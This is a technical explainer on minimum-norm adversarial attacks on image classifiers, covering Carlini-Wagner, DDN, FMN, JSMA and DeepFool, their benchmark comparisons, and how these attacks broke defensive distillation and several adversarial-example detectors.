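f(x′) = max(largest other logit − z(t), −κ)

The confidence parameter κ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes the input. f falls until the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit by κ, or equals it when κ = 0. Adversarial examples made with a high κ are more likely to fool other models too.

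κ has to be zero when the attack is used to measure distance, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. In the two-input example, setting κ to 0.5 moves the margin at the end point from 0 to −0.5. The perturbation becomes (0.18, 0.24), with length 0.3, so a tester who forgot to reset κ would overstate the distance to the boundary by 50%.

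For an untargeted attack, f becomes max(margin, −κ). Running the targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the closest result is more thorough but takes more computation.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner start it from several random points. They draw these points from a ball around the original image whose radius is the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far.

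The last part of the attack is rounding, because the attack treats pixel values as continuous but an image file stores only 256 levels. Rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a budget of 0.1, but it can matter for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes much smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target for each image, the mean L2 distance was 0.17. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that would be 0.003 per value, less than one level (1/255, or about 0.004).

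Rounding can undo an attack even in the two-input example. The values 0.62 and 0.66 correspond to levels 158.1 and 168.3, and rounding them to 158 and 168 leaves a margin of +0.006, so the classifier is right again. Raising the first value by one level, to 159, restores the misclassification, with a margin of −0.006 and a total change of length 0.201. Carlini and Wagner repair their images the same way when necessary, using a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed.

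In the test of the seven functions, the attack tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 steps per image and target. Most of these steps were a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum after 1,000 steps in 92% of runs. Carlini and Wagner estimated that the attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, though no single attack took more than a few minutes.

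### How small the changes were

The finished L2 attack succeeded on every image, with these mean distances:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest target | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Random target | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Hardest target | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The MNIST distances are lower than those in the test of the seven functions, possibly because that test reported squared distances, so the two sets shouldn't be compared. DeepFool, an earlier attack, treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model and repeats. By these figures, its perturbations were 1.6 to 5 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner attack's.

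Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, could not reproduce such a large gap. They used a different implementation of DeepFool and found median distances on CIFAR-10 of 0.150 for DeepFool and 0.145 for Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, DeepFool had the lower median, 0.27 against 0.40, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. On MNIST, DeepFool did much worse and failed on about a quarter of the images. The measured gap between two attacks therefore depends partly on how they are implemented.

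### What goes wrong in use

The most common temptation is to save time by cutting the number of steps. Rony and colleagues measured what this costs. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps each, and then with only 100 steps in total, either all at one value of c or divided among four. For the short runs, they first searched for the best learning rate and starting constant. Their own attack, DDN, is in the last two rows:

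| Attack | MNIST, median L2 | CIFAR-10, median L2 | ImageNet, median L2 | ImageNet, run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 steps | 1.740 | 0.154 | 1.338 | 6 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 steps | 1.641 | 0.162 | 0.959 | 5 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 1.412 | 0.145 | 0.398 | 35 hours |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.451 | 0.133 | 0.323 | 10 minutes |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.434 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 99 minutes |

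On ImageNet, the run with four values of c made the same network look more than three times as robust as the full run did. The short runs did even worse on targeted attacks. With the hardest target for each MNIST image, the full attack always succeeded, but success fell to 69.9% with four values of c and 25 steps for each, and to 31.7% with one value and 100 steps.

A poor range for c has similar effects. On MNIST, the best constant varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and adversarially trained models often needed higher values. A range that suits an ordinary network may therefore be too low for an adversarially trained one. If all the values are too low, the attack fails on images that do have nearby adversarial examples. If they are all too high, it succeeds but overestimates the distance to the nearest one. Both errors make the network look more robust than it is.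 A tester can look for this problem by checking whether many of the best constants lie at either end of the range.

### DDN: changing the length at every step

The search for c is the expensive part, since each new value means another complete run. DDN, short for Decoupled Direction and Norm, does without c. Instead of weighing distance against misclassification, it fixes the length of the perturbation at each step and adjusts that length as it goes:

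1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to length 1 and add a small multiple of it to δ.
2. If the current image is already adversarial, shrink the allowed length by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale δ to exactly that length, clip the image to [0,1] and round it to 256 levels.

Scaling the gradient fixes the problem of a cross-entropy gradient that starts tiny and then grows by several orders of magnitude, but it doesn't help when the gradient has rounded to zero.

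On the linear two-input example, every gradient points along (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the shortest route to the boundary, so the attack only has to find the length of the change. Ignoring rounding, the length starts at 1.05 and shrinks by 5% at each step while the classifier is wrong. It is 0.203 at step 33 and 0.193 at step 34, where the classifier is right again. After that, the change alternately crosses the boundary and falls short of it. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, and by step 45 the attack has found an adversarial example of length 0.2004.

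On ordinary networks, the median change found by 100 steps of DDN came within 3% of the full Carlini-Wagner attack's median on MNIST and was smaller on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 levels during the attack, which if anything put DDN at a disadvantage.

Which attack was stronger depended on the network. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, with an L2 budget of 1.5, DDN was stronger, lowering accuracy to 69.9%, compared with 73.0% for Carlini-Wagner. On an undefended MNIST network, Carlini-Wagner was stronger, with 42.1% compared with 45.2% for DDN. When Rony and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that DDN, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool had found for each image, accuracy on the adversarially trained network fell further, to 67.3%. So even the full Carlini-Wagner attack had missed closer adversarial examples for some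 images.

### FMN: the same idea for other distances

DDN works only for L2 distance. Pintor and colleagues extended the idea in their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which also works for L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L∞. Like DDN, FMN alternates between changing the allowed length ε and changing δ, but it differs in three main ways. It follows the gradient of the margin instead of the cross-entropy, because the margin saturates less. It shortens δ only when δ is longer than ε, whereas DDN always rescales δ to length ε. It also changes ε by smaller amounts over time, so that the attack settles at the boundary.

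FMN also estimates its first ε. Until it has found an adversarial example, it treats the margin as linear and sets

ε = current length of δ + margin / size of the margin's gradient

The gradient's size is its Euclidean length for L2 distance and the sum of its absolute slopes for L∞. In the two-input example, the estimates are 1/5 = 0.2 for L2 and 1/7 for L∞, which are the exact minimum distances. On a real network, the estimate is only a starting point, which the later steps correct.

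Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset, allowing 1,000 forward passes per run and keeping the best of 10 to 16 runs with different settings for each image. The table gives the median L2 distance for untargeted attacks and, in brackets, the number of passes each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final value:

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
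| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 (110) | 1.46 (12) | 1.41 (16) |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 4.22 (799) | 1.71 (136) | 1.23 (94) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.67 (67) | 0.64 (13) | 0.61 (28) |

The second row shows that Carlini-Wagner can make a classifier look more robust than it is. The attack put the typical distance to the boundary at 4.22, but FMN found adversarial examples at less than a third of that distance. The test puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage, though, because Pintor and colleagues gave it nine values of c with up to 250 steps each, and 1,000 passes are enough for only four full runs. The result therefore shows how the attack performs when time is short, which is also how many testers would run it. *HO-FMN* (2024) later added an automatic search for FMN's settings.

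### Where Carlini-Wagner stands now

Papers that introduce a new attack nearly always report that it beats older ones. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench partly for this reason, and gave every attack the same networks and images, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

Their score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any attack achieved. For every image, they take the smallest successful distance found by any of the 102 implementations. These distances give a curve of accuracy against ε, and the score depends on how closely an attack's own curve follows it:

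optimality = (B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the best curve)

B is the clean accuracy times the smallest ε at which the best curve reaches zero. Of the five images from the first section, one is misclassified from the start and the others have best distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7. B is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the area under the best curve is 0.214. If another attack matches the first two distances but finds larger ones, 0.4 and 0.9, for the last two images, the area under its curve up to 0.7 is 0.234. Its optimality is then (0.56 − 0.234)/(0.56 − 0.214) = 0.326/0.346, or 94%.

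For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the top five were:

| Attack | Optimality |
| --- | --- |
| DDN | 92.9% |
| APGD | 92.9% |
| Targeted APGD | 92.2% |
| PDGD | 91.7% |
| FMN | 90.8% |

AutoAttack uses APGD, a variant of PGD with an automatic step size. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so Cinà and colleagues added a search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. DDN came first on ImageNet as well.

Carlini-Wagner was not in the top five on either dataset, but it wasn't among the five worst L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Its default settings in most libraries use up to 10,000 steps for each value of c, while Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 passes. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence of how a full-length run would perform, but good evidence that DDN and FMN make better use of a small amount of computing time.

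Almost all the top-ranked attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its original size no longer determines the step size. None keeps a fixed step size, and only a few use Adam. An attack's score also depends on its implementation. For L1 distance on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the library ART, where the default of five random starts used up the allowed passes.

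No attack reached 100% optimality, so each one missed a smaller perturbation that another found for some images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. A greedy procedure divides a fixed number of passes among the attacks, at each stage giving more to the attack that gains the most optimality per added pass. Some attacks receive only 100 to 200 of the 1,000 passes available to each, because running them longer rarely finds a smaller perturbation. On 13 defences that weren't used to choose the combination, the L2 version matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

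## Adapting the Carlini-Wagner attack to few pixels or to a limit on every value

Carlini and Wagner also built versions of their attack for L0 and L∞ distance. Neither distance can simply replace the squared L2 length in the objective, because gradient descent needs a distance that falls a little whenever the perturbation shrinks a little. In the two-input example, shrinking the change from (0.12, 0.16) to (0.11, 0.16) leaves the L0 distance at 2 and the L∞ distance at 0.16. The L0 distance drops only when an entry reaches exactly zero, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. The L∞ distance has a useful gradient only for the largest entry.

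### Few pixels: freezing the least useful one

The L0 version uses the L2 attack as a tool. At first every pixel may change, and the attack then takes pixels away:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free.
2. Estimate how much each free pixel contributed to the success.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least, at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again, starting from the last solution.
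5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last adversarial example it found.

The estimate in step 2 is g(i) · δ(i), where g is the gradient of f at the adversarial example. Here g(i) is the effect on f of one unit of change in pixel i, and δ(i) is how much the pixel changed.

In the two-input example, the L2 attack finds (0.12, 0.16). The first input lowers the margin by 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 and the second by 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, so the attack freezes the first. The second input must then remove the whole margin of 1 alone, which takes a change of 0.25. Freezing that input too would leave nothing to change, so the attack returns (0, 0.25). The L0 distance falls from 2 to 1, and the L2 distance rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

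Programming the attack exactly as the paper prints it can freeze the wrong pixel. Carlini and Wagner's printed rule freezes the pixel with the smallest g(i) · δ(i). But f falls on the way to the adversarial example, so the two products are −0.36 and −0.64, and the rule freezes the input with −0.64, which is the more useful one. Their explanation treats the product as the amount by which f is reduced, which would mean freezing the other input. The released code matches this explanation, because it multiplies the absolute change by the absolute gradient and freezes the pixels with the smallest results (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*). Including the gradient helps, since Carlini and Wagner got L0 distances 1.5 times as high when they ranked pixels by δ(i) alone.

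The code also freezes several pixels per round to save time. It stops freezing pixels in a round after the first one whose contribution exceeds 0.01, or once it has frozen about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, this second limit is 10 pixels when all 1,024 pixels have changed and 3 when 100 changed pixels remain. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0* (Villalba, 2020), a version that also handles speech, uses much looser limits. Villalba explains in a comment that the 0.01 limit makes the attack remove one value at a time, which is too slow for audio.

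On colour images, Carlini's code adds up a pixel's three colour changes before taking the absolute value, so a pixel whose red rises by 0.3 and whose blue falls by 0.3 counts as unchanged. The code may then freeze that pixel early even though it matters to the attack.

Even with a perfect ranking, the attack doesn't always find the fewest pixels. Suppose the second input had started at 0.8 instead of 0.5, with the same margin. The attack would still freeze the first input, because 0.36 is less than 0.64. It would then fail, because the second input could rise by only 0.2, which removes 0.8 of the margin, and it would return the two-input change. Moving the first input alone by a little over 0.33 would have worked. Carlini and Wagner call the result minimal but possibly not minimum.

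The L0 attack needs a different search for the constant c from the one in the L2 attack. The constant starts at a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles after each failure until the attack succeeds or c passes a fixed limit. Starting each round from the last solution saves computation, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly. This makes the L0 attack about as fast on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the L2 attack run from a single starting point, but the L0 attack is much slower on ImageNet.

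### JSMA: adding pixels instead of removing them

The main earlier L0 attack worked in the opposite direction, starting with the original image and changing two more pixels at each step. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), and later papers call it the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA.

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class's output with respect to every pixel. For each pair of pixels, the attack uses it to compute a, the rate at which raising both pixels raises the target class's output, and b, the rate at which doing so raises the total output of the other classes. A pair qualifies if a is positive and b is negative, and its score is a · |b|. The attack raises both pixels of the highest-scoring pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network predicts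 the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. A second version of the score selects pixels to darken.

Papernot and colleagues search over pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has a = 4 and b = 0.2, and another has a = −1 and b = −3. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have a = 3 and b = −2.8, for a score of 8.4. This can happen only if the attack uses logits, because probabilities add up to 1, so the other classes lose exactly what the target class gains and b is always −a.

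On MNIST, JSMA reached the chosen class in 97% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Papernot and colleagues also started from an empty image and could clearly recognise the target digit for classes 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attacks, none of the digits were recognisable, so the earlier result may not show that the network had learned what those digits look like.

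Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels works better than adding them because a finished adversarial example shows which pixels contributed little, whereas JSMA must select pixels before it is clear which will be useful. Their attack also lets the remaining pixels take any value and readjusts them all after each removal, while JSMA sets each chosen pixel to an extreme.

### L∞: penalising every large value

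For L∞ distance, Carlini and Wagner first tried the obvious objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞

Suppose two entries of δ are 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term lowers only the first, so f can still raise the second. After one step they may be 0.49 and 0.50, and the distance term then lowers only the second. Gradient descent can go back and forth like this with almost no progress. On a CIFAR-10 image, the distance term normally acts on just one of the 3,072 values at each step.

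The cure is to penalise every entry above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum over i of (δ(i) − τ)⁺

The penalty now applies to both large entries at once. The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack finds a solution with every entry below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. The attack chooses c by doubling, as in the L0 attack.

As printed, this formula penalises only increases, so an attack could darken a pixel by 0.9 without penalty. *attack_cw.py*, a later implementation based on the Foolbox library's L2 attack, and *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* (Villalba, 2020) use the absolute value |δ(i)| instead. Both also save rounds by lowering τ to the largest change found before multiplying by 0.9, and both stop once τ reaches 1/256.

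Reducing τ by 10% at a time limits the attack's precision. In the two-input example, the smallest possible L∞ distance is 1/7, or about 0.143. Without the shortcut, τ is 0.150 after 18 reductions and 0.135 after 19. The attack can't get every entry of the change below 0.135, so it may stop with a largest change of almost 0.150, about 5% more than necessary.

### DeepFool: stepping to a linear boundary

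For L2 distance, the earlier attack in the comparison was DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the fact that the nearest boundary point of a linear classifier has an exact formula. With two classes, the shortest step is

δ = −margin · g / ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the image. In the linear two-input example, g is (−3, −4) and the step is (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16), the same point that the Carlini-Wagner attack finds. DeepFool gets there in one step and needs no constant c. With more classes, it computes the distance to each wrong class's linear boundary and steps to the nearest. For L∞ distance, it moves every value by the same amount, which equals FMN's first estimate of ε.

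On a curved classifier, DeepFool repeats the step from each new point. With the earlier curved margin, 1 − 3δ1 − 4δ2 + 30δ1², the first step again goes to (0.12, 0.16), but the margin there is still 0.43. The second step leads to (0.066, 0.211) and the third to (0.061, 0.232), where the margin is almost zero and the L2 length is 0.240. The nearest boundary point is at about (0.039, 0.232), with length 0.235. DeepFool ends 2% too far away because each step is chosen to be the shortest route from the current point, without regard to the total distance from the original image. It then lengthens the result by another 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

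Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. They measured the length of each perturbation as a share of the image's length. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 2.3% for DeepFool and 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool averaged 0.19% and FGSM 4.7%. This gap overstates DeepFool's advantage, since FGSM is designed for L∞ distance and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

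### How much closer the new attacks came

Carlini and Wagner tested the L0 and L∞ versions on 1,000 images per dataset. For FGSM and the iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. JSMA-Z is JSMA computed from logits, and JSMA-F is JSMA computed from probabilities. The table gives mean distances for successful attacks only, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

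| Attack | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random target | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, random target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **L0** | | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5.9 | 13 | 48 | 410 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 58 | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| JSMA-F | 25 | 110 | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| **L∞** | | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) |
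| Iterative gradient sign | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) |

The gain is clearest for L0. The better of the two JSMA versions changed 2 to about 6 times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack, across MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for easy, random and hard targets.

Carlini and Wagner didn't measure JSMA's 0% success rate on ImageNet. The images have 299 × 299 × 3 values, so checking every pair would take about 2³⁶ operations, or 69 billion, at each step. Without the search over pairs, JSMA's success rate fell sharply, so they recorded it as always failing. The 0% therefore shows that JSMA needed too much computation for large images. In an earlier version of the paper, they ran a modified, untargeted JSMA on ImageNet. It succeeded on 95% of images and changed a mean of 109 pixels, against 45.5 for their own attack, which suggests a gap of a little over two to one.

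The reported gain over DeepFool was also large for L2, but it has held up less well. Rony and colleagues later found that the two attacks performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10.

The L∞ results are much closer. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean change of 0.0092, 18% more than the 0.0078 that iterative gradient sign needed. The coarse steps in τ may account for part of this difference. The result, from Carlini and Wagner's own table, contradicts the second half of the claim in their abstract that their attacks are "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones. In the untargeted ImageNet test, all three attacks tied at 0.004, or about 1/255, which is the smallest possible change to a pixel value.

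The L∞ version did outperform the other attacks on harder tasks. When the target was the class to which the ImageNet network assigned the lowest probability, it always succeeded, with a mean change of 0.01, while the iterative attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean change of 0.03. FGSM never succeeded.

### What the improvement costs

Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L∞ attack, like their L2 attack, is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks. The difference is only about tenfold for iterative gradient sign, which is itself slow. Their L0 attack is significantly faster than the original JSMA code, but 2 to 10 times slower than their own version of JSMA, which they made 50 times faster.

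These ratios are rough. Carlini and Wagner wrote their L2 attack to process hundreds of images at once, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but did not do the same for the L0 and L∞ versions. They didn't publish exact times because they thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none.

The extra time led to a large improvement for L0, but for L∞ on CIFAR-10 with random targets, about ten times the computation reduced the mean distance only from 0.014 to 0.013. A tester working with small images and an L∞ limit therefore gains little by replacing a well-run iterative attack with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

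## Testing defences with the Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner first used their attacks on defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped almost every attack tried on it. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted the defence from a method for making networks smaller.

### Defensive distillation

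In ordinary distillation, a small network learns to copy a large one. It trains on the large network's probabilities instead of plain labels. A badly written 7 might come with 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", which tells the small network that the two digits look alike. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and adds a temperature T to the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

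At T = 1 this is the usual softmax. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 4, 3 and 0 give 72%, 27% and 1% at T = 1, but at T = 100 all three probabilities lie between 32% and 34%. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at T, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, also at T.
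4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a network trained at a high temperature T should react less to small changes in its input, because the derivatives of its probabilities contain a factor of 1/T. They expected the trained weights to keep this property after T returned to 1, but they offered this as an intuition and left the formal analysis for later.

They tested the defence with JSMA, allowing it to change at most 112 input values. For each network they took 100 images and tried all nine wrong classes, or 900 attempts. The attack reached its target this often:

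| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The 0.45% success rate on MNIST is four successes in 900 attempts. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

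### Why the earlier attacks failed

The problem is in step 4. Suppose a network with two classes learns to give the correct one a probability of 99.9%. The two logits must differ by 6.9 at T = 1 but by 690 at T = 100, so training at T = 100 makes the logits about a hundred times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured an 83-fold increase, from 5.8 to 482.

Once T drops back to 1, logits this large make the gradients of the probabilities round to zero. This stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used, but the adversarial examples still existed. In the two-input example, the nearest adversarial example stays at (0.12, 0.16) when the margin is 100 times larger. The Carlini-Wagner attack still finds it because it works on the logits and searches for c, and the smallest c that succeeds falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

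Carlini and Wagner confirmed the diagnosis by replacing the cross-entropy in the L-BFGS attack with their logit difference, which made the attack work on distilled networks again. They note that dividing the logits by T would also keep the attack's gradients from vanishing.

JSMA-Z, which uses logits, failed as well, although its gradients don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to its treating all logits as equally important. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises that of a very unlikely class by 15, JSMA-Z rejects the pixel, even though the unlikely class's probability stays near zero. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits. But multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every pixel pair's score by 10,000, so JSMA-Z would still pick the same pixels in the same order. The distilled network must therefore also differ from the ordinary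 one in some other way.

A small fix to JSMA was enough to defeat defensive distillation on MNIST. In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T, took gradients of the resulting probabilities and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. They in effect chose the pixel that raised the target's probability fastest. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

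### What the three attacks found

The full Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image, under all three distances and on both datasets. These are the mean distances for random targets, with distillation at T = 100:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
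| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Papernot and colleagues had estimated that distillation raised the share of input values an attacker must change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%, about ninefold. With the stronger L0 attack, distillation raised the number of pixels an attacker must change by 19%.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments. But the mean distance found by the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images.

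Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". This is fair for MNIST but too strong for CIFAR-10, where the mean L2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the L∞ distance rose by a similar proportion. If distillation had only made the logits larger, every distance would have stayed the same, so the increase is another sign that it changed more than their scale. The temperature experiment covered only MNIST, so it can't show what caused the increase. Still, an L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by less than 3 of its 256 levels. Any robustness that distillation added on CIFAR-10 was far less than the drop in JSMA's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11% had suggested.

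Papernot later extended the method to deal with its numerical problems, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

### Transferring high-confidence examples

Carlini and Wagner broke distillation a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network and tried the resulting images on the distilled one. An adversarial example that only just crosses the first network's boundary may not cross the second's, so they raised the confidence parameter κ to push the images further across. At κ = 20, the target's logit leads every other by 20, so the first network assigns the target about 485 million times the probability of any other class.

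Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with the attack's confidence parameter, κ, and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. Distilling the second network made transfer harder but did not prevent it, as the share still reached 100% at κ = 40.

To repeat the test on another defence, a tester trains an undefended model for the same task, attacks it at increasing values of κ and counts how many of the resulting images also fool the defended model. κ is measured on the undefended model's logits. On a distilled network, whose logits are some 80 times larger, κ = 20 would be a very small lead. A higher κ also makes the perturbation larger, so the tester has to check that the images are still within the distance limit.

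If the images transfer, the defence has failed, even if it completely blocks gradients, but the defended model may still have adversarial examples of its own if they don't. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses transfer to test a randomized CIFAR-10 defence. The defence kept 76.63% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, but according to the paper, the transfer results suggest that stronger attacks might lower this figure.

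### Ten detectors

After defences like distillation had failed to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, researchers tried to detect and reject such inputs instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The developers of seven of the ten had not released their code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those detectors themselves. They used the targeted L2 attack with three levels of knowledge:

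- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks that and relies on transfer.

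The zero-knowledge attack comes first because it is the easiest to withstand. If it gets past the detector, the defence has already failed. The limited-knowledge attack is worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

For the perfect-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner needed a single function to minimise. When the detector is a neural network with score D(x), positive for "adversarial", they treat its verdict as one more class, with the logit

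(D(x) + 1) · (largest logit of the classifier)

With logits of 4, 3 and 0 again, a detector score of 0.5 makes the extra logit 6, so the input is classified as "adversarial". A score of −0.5 makes the extra logit 2, so the classifier's original answer is kept. This works as long as the classifier's largest logit is positive. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack can then run on the enlarged set of classes. Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear, so that one value of c can work along the whole path.

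The table summarises the results, giving mean L2 distances first for the unprotected network and then for the protected one. A dash means the study gives no separate figure. Principal components are fixed patterns that add up to an image, ordered by how much the training images vary along each.

| What the detector uses | Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.26 (MNIST) |
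| A second network that sees the image | 98% caught (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.31 (MNIST) |
| A second network that sees inner layers | 81% caught, 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 → 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
| A classifier limited to the first components | – | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false alarms (MNIST) | – |
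| A statistical test on sets of images | No difference found in sets of 100 | – |
| Closeness to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Disagreement between randomized runs | 75% caught (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST), about 5 times as far (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring the image | 80% of examples undone | No increase |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. The third detector had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA, but its 28% false-alarm rate against the Carlini-Wagner attack would make it useless in most settings. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, it would reject about 280 harmless images for each adversarial one it might catch. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many adversarial examples a detector catches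 when it wrongly rejects 1% of normal images.

Two detectors seemed to work, one because of a peculiarity of MNIST and the other because of a poorly chosen loss. The first used the image's principal components, and on MNIST, adversarial examples did differ from normal images in the last components. Those components mostly describe the border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST. A typical attack brightens a few border pixels slightly, and the detector picks up the change. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on that dataset.

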